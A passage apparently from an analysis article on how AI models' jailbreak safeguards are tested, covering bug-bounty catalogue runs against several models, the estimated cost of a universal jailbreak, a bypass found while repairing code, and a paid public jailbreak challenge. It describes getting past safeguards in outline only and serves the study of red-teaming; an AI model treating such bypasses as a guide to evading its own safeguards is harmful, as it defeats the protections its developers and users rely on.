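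Copying known prompts now works much less often against these models. 0DIN, the AI bug bounty program where Hall works, runs its whole catalog of known jailbreaks against each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall expects the Fable 5 count to rise because the suspension cut the test short. The article doesn't say how harmful the requests were, which may be why its result differs from that of the tester who got no harmful answers with 30 public techniques. FAR.AI also started from mostly public techniques, and it put the cost of a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 above $14,200.

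Amateurs and ordinary users still try a wider range of requests than a small team can plan. Professionals reported the Amazon bypass, for example, but it took no special knowledge of jailbreaks, and any programmer could have come across it while repairing code. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report such a narrow gap. Amateurs and ordinary users also encounter the false alarms, which attackers rarely look for.

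The public demo shows that an open call can still produce a serious finding. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 per hour of searching, and received four complete solutions within a week. It did not publish the winners' occupations, so it's unclear how much of this amateurs did. Anthropic also banned nobody and kept the system the same all week, advantages that an amateur attacking the commercial product doesn't have.

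Outsiders can also examine what public attackers post. AISI shared most of its early results only with governments and AI companies, and testers who work for a developer may not be free to publish. Pliny's post was weak evidence of danger, but it led Anthropic to explain which safeguards it relies on and which it expects people to get around. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program where researchers can have possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 checked.
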